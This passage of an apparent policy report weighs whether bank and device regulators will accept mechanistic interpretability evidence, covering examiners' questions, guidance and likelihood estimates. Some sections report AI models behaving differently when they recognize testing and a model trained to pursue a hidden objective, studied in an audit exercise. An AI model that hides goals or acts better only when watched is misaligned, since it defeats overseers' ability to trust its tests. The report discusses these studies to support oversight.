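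Benchmarking against a second model, often called a challenger, works even on closed models and could reveal many kinds of error, such as a summary that omits a large debt. It is less useful for testing the claim about names, because names may affect both models in the same way.

More testing is usually the easiest option. Going from 1,000 name swaps to 10,000 mostly requires more computing time, and would let the bank detect much rarer effects. Outcomes analysis would be slower but, unlike a name swap, would show whether the ratings are accurate.

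Finally, the bank could use the model more narrowly, for example by deleting the names first. A new interpretability tool could help find other details that still reveal the applicant's gender or ethnicity, such as an email address. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a target model's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions sometimes mention traits that the target model could infer about a user, such as gender. The researchers have released versions of the tool for popular open models. Its training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a validator should use the descriptions only to decide what to test next.

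For the loan summarizer, the bank should take the rating from a scorecard, delete the names and run more name swaps before it pays for internal tests. The maker of the chest X-ray network has fewer alternatives, because a scorecard can't be used on a scan and the maker can't delete a misleading cue it doesn't know about. The maker also holds the weights and controls when they change, so an internal finding can remain current for longer. If the network performs unexpectedly badly at one hospital, and the usual step of breaking down results by patient and scanner doesn't explain why, probes and interventions would be worth the cost.

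## How are supervisors likely to treat it?

Supervisors decide how much mechanistic interpretability evidence counts, though banks and device makers can judge whether it is worth producing. So far, no bank supervisor or device regulator appears to require a probe or a causal intervention, and examiners' current questions about AI are mostly about other topics.

### What examiners ask

In June 2026, Reuters reported that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) summarizes the questions, which covered controls, client data, vendors and their subcontractors, and plans for failures. Examiners asked whether a bank could shut a system down, and whether the system could access or infer data beyond its authorized limits.

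A bank can list the records a language model may read, but the list won't show what the model infers from them. Internal evidence could help with this. For example, a probe might reveal that a customer's pregnancy is readable from the model's activations even though no record mentions it. The bank would then know to check whether it affects the model's answers. However, an examiner would probably accept a test of the answers alone.

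By October, supervisors' questions had shifted toward security. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators were asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Scrutiny of Chinese technology could make internal evidence harder to obtain, because a bank that avoided DeepSeek and Qwen would have fewer open-weight models to study.

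Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that the OCC's November framework for examiners isn't binding, but that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Banks will therefore probably spend their money on the oversight and testing that the framework emphasizes.

State examiners may matter more for generative AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The playbook covers generative systems, which the federal model risk guidance excludes (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). In November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) described state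 expectations for documenting how institutions use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. A bank could use a patching experiment to help document any of these, but an inventory, test results and complaint records would probably meet the same expectations.

### The request for information

When the federal agencies replaced their model risk guidance in April, they promised to publish a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

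A request for information only gathers views, but agencies often use one to prepare new guidance, and the law firm Goodwin expected that here. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report that lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, along with validation problems "where industry approaches are evolving". The OCC therefore recognizes the problem that interpretability researchers are working on. If the request is issued, the researchers' most useful reply would be a worked example from a bank, showing what the method cost and what share of deliberately planted faults it found.

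Supervisors are unlikely to be demanding about interpretability evidence, given the agencies' wider direction. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk AI, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. On August 27, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a joint rule that Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) describes as reshaping supervision around material financial risk. Under that rule, an examiner would struggle to criticize a bank for lacking an interpretability test unless the gap could plausibly lead to a serious loss.

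State attorneys general have urged Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. But stricter oversight of agents wouldn't necessarily involve examining their internals. Legislators could instead require spending limits, human approval or a way to switch the agent off.

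A separate proposal to revise guidance on third-party risk could do more for mechanistic evidence than the request for information. The four federal agencies behind it extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). If the final guidance encouraged banks to ask for independent tests of a vendor's model, specialists with access to the weights would have a reason to offer such tests.

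### When a model cannot be explained

The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, addressed unexplainable models in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable, and that a bank using a complex model may be unable to meet supervisors' current expectations. It proposes that supervisors consider accepting less explainability in return for better performance, provided the bank assesses the risks and manages them with adequate safeguards.

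For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests restricting complex AI to certain types of risk and exposure, or applying an output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce that amount. If the standard formula gives $100 million and the floor is 72.5%, the bank must hold at least $72.5 million, even if the model wrongly produces a lower figure.

This approach treats a lack of explanation as a risk that a supervisor can contain. A floor is much easier to check than a claim about a circuit. A bank could still use mechanistic evidence to argue for a wider range of exposures or a less restrictive safeguard, but it would have to show that the evidence reduced the chance of a costly error. Nobody seems to have shown that for a real capital model.

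### Device pilots and European standards

Neither the FDA nor the MHRA appears to have run a public pilot that relies on mechanistic evidence. The closest opportunity is probably the MHRA's AI Airlock, which started in 2024 and lets device makers work through regulatory problems, including explainability, with the agency. In finance, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs AI Live Testing, where firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support. A firm could bring mechanistic evidence to either program and learn how a regulator reacts before relying on it in an application.

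In the EU, much depends on technical standards. Once the European Commission has cited a harmonized standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

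The standards on transparency and human oversight matter most, because Articles 13 and 14 of the Act leave open what it means to "interpret" an output. These standards are unlikely to require probes or interventions, because they must also cover credit models built from decision trees. An optional annex on testing neural networks is more plausible and would give a notified body something to compare a maker's experiment with.

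### The disagreement over testing internals

Tripathy and Buckmann, who ran the mortgage study, favor testing a model's internals as well as its outputs, because similar approval rates can hide an internal difference that another prompt or further training might bring out.

Others think existing methods are good enough. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Patrick Harker ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, so he knows the examiners' side well.

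*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which draws on 10 interviews and a survey of 370 governance executives, finds that companies using AI agents increasingly want to know what an agent is connected to and which permissions it has inherited, and care less about how the underlying model reaches an answer. One reason is that some companies have thousands of agents, many built by employees with no technical training, and nobody could run a patching study on each.

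*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly predicts that compliance for agents will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's written reasoning. According to the paper, a full mechanistic understanding of agents on long tasks is far beyond current capabilities, but narrower work, such as studying the circuits involved in following harmful instructions, is tractable in the near term.

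Practitioners' priorities slow voluntary adoption. The finance professionals interviewed by Evite and colleagues put accuracy and compliance first, then judged whether a tool was practical by its speed and cost. Evite and colleagues also note that business users mainly need explanations they can use, for example to write a file note or answer a regulator's question. A three-week study of activations serves that need poorly unless someone can reduce it to a sentence that a second analyst can check.

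The disagreement is largely about whether internal tests find serious faults that output tests miss. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of this comparison, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without either failed. This is encouraging, but the training data may have helped as much as the weights, and the experiment used a single model with a deliberately planted fault. A bank supervisor would want the same comparison on lending models with many different faults, including a count of false alarms.

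### A precedent from AI developers

AI developers already use evidence from models' internals in the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined whether the model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. The researchers found directions in the model's activations associated with recognizing a test, suppressed them by steering, and repeated some of the tests. Misaligned behavior increased in some cases.

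Anthropic used this result to judge how far it could trust its behavioral tests. The steering work supported a broader assessment that relied heavily on the model's behavior, and an intervention could play the same role in a bank's validation file. A bank that tests a lending model on invented applications could use a similar check. If the model's activations distinguish those applications from real ones, the bank has a reason to repeat the tests with real ones.

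The precedent is limited because Anthropic chose its own method and decided for itself whether the result was good enough. It also employs many of the people who invented these techniques, so a supervisor can't assume that an ordinary bank would do the work equally well.

### Three routes

Supervisors could continue to treat mechanistic evidence as a voluntary supplement to a validation file, come to expect it for high-impact models, or formally require it. The probabilities below are judgments about what will happen by the end of 2030, and reasonable people could double or halve the lower two.

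| Route | What would count | Probability | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary supplement | A bank or device maker publicly reports using a causal intervention in a validation file or regulatory submission | 80% | An FDA summary mentions one, or a vendor offers customers a report on one |
| Expected practice | A supervisor, or an industry framework that supervisors use, names such tests as normal for some high-impact models | 15% | The request for information asks about them, or examiners receive training in them |
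| Formal requirement | A binding rule for banks or devices requires a test of a model's internals | 2% | A draft rule or harmonized standard specifies a test and a pass mark |

Institutions can use mechanistic interpretability voluntarily under existing rules, but they need access to the model's weights, staff who can run and challenge the experiments, and a specific question that cheaper tests leave open. Makers of imaging devices are the most likely to have all three. Banks may use the methods without disclosing it, because validation files are confidential, so public reports will probably understate adoption.

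Before providing interpretability evidence could become expected practice, researchers would have to show that a standard method reliably finds planted faults and that independent teams reach compatible results. The affected institutions would also need access to enough specialists. The change could then come through industry instead of a regulator. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop a framework that already lists 230 control objectives, many tied to evidence that should withstand audit and supervisory review. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that state regulators look to guidance like this to understand emerging best practices. If a later edition of the framework listed causal interventions as suitable evidence for bias testing, examiners might start asking large banks why they hadn't run any.

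A formal requirement would need all of that, plus a reason for legislators or regulators to prescribe a technique. The most likely reason is a serious failure that ordinary testing missed and a test of the model's internals would clearly have caught. Even then, a regulator could require the result, such as proof that a model's decisions don't depend on race, and let each institution choose its method. That would be better policy, because a rule that named today's methods could keep banks using them after researchers had found flaws in them.

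A legal settlement might require tests of a model's internals before any rule does. If a state attorney general accused a lender of discrimination, the two sides could agree to have an outside expert test the model's internals as well as its decisions. The settlement would bind only that lender, but other lenders' lawyers would read it.
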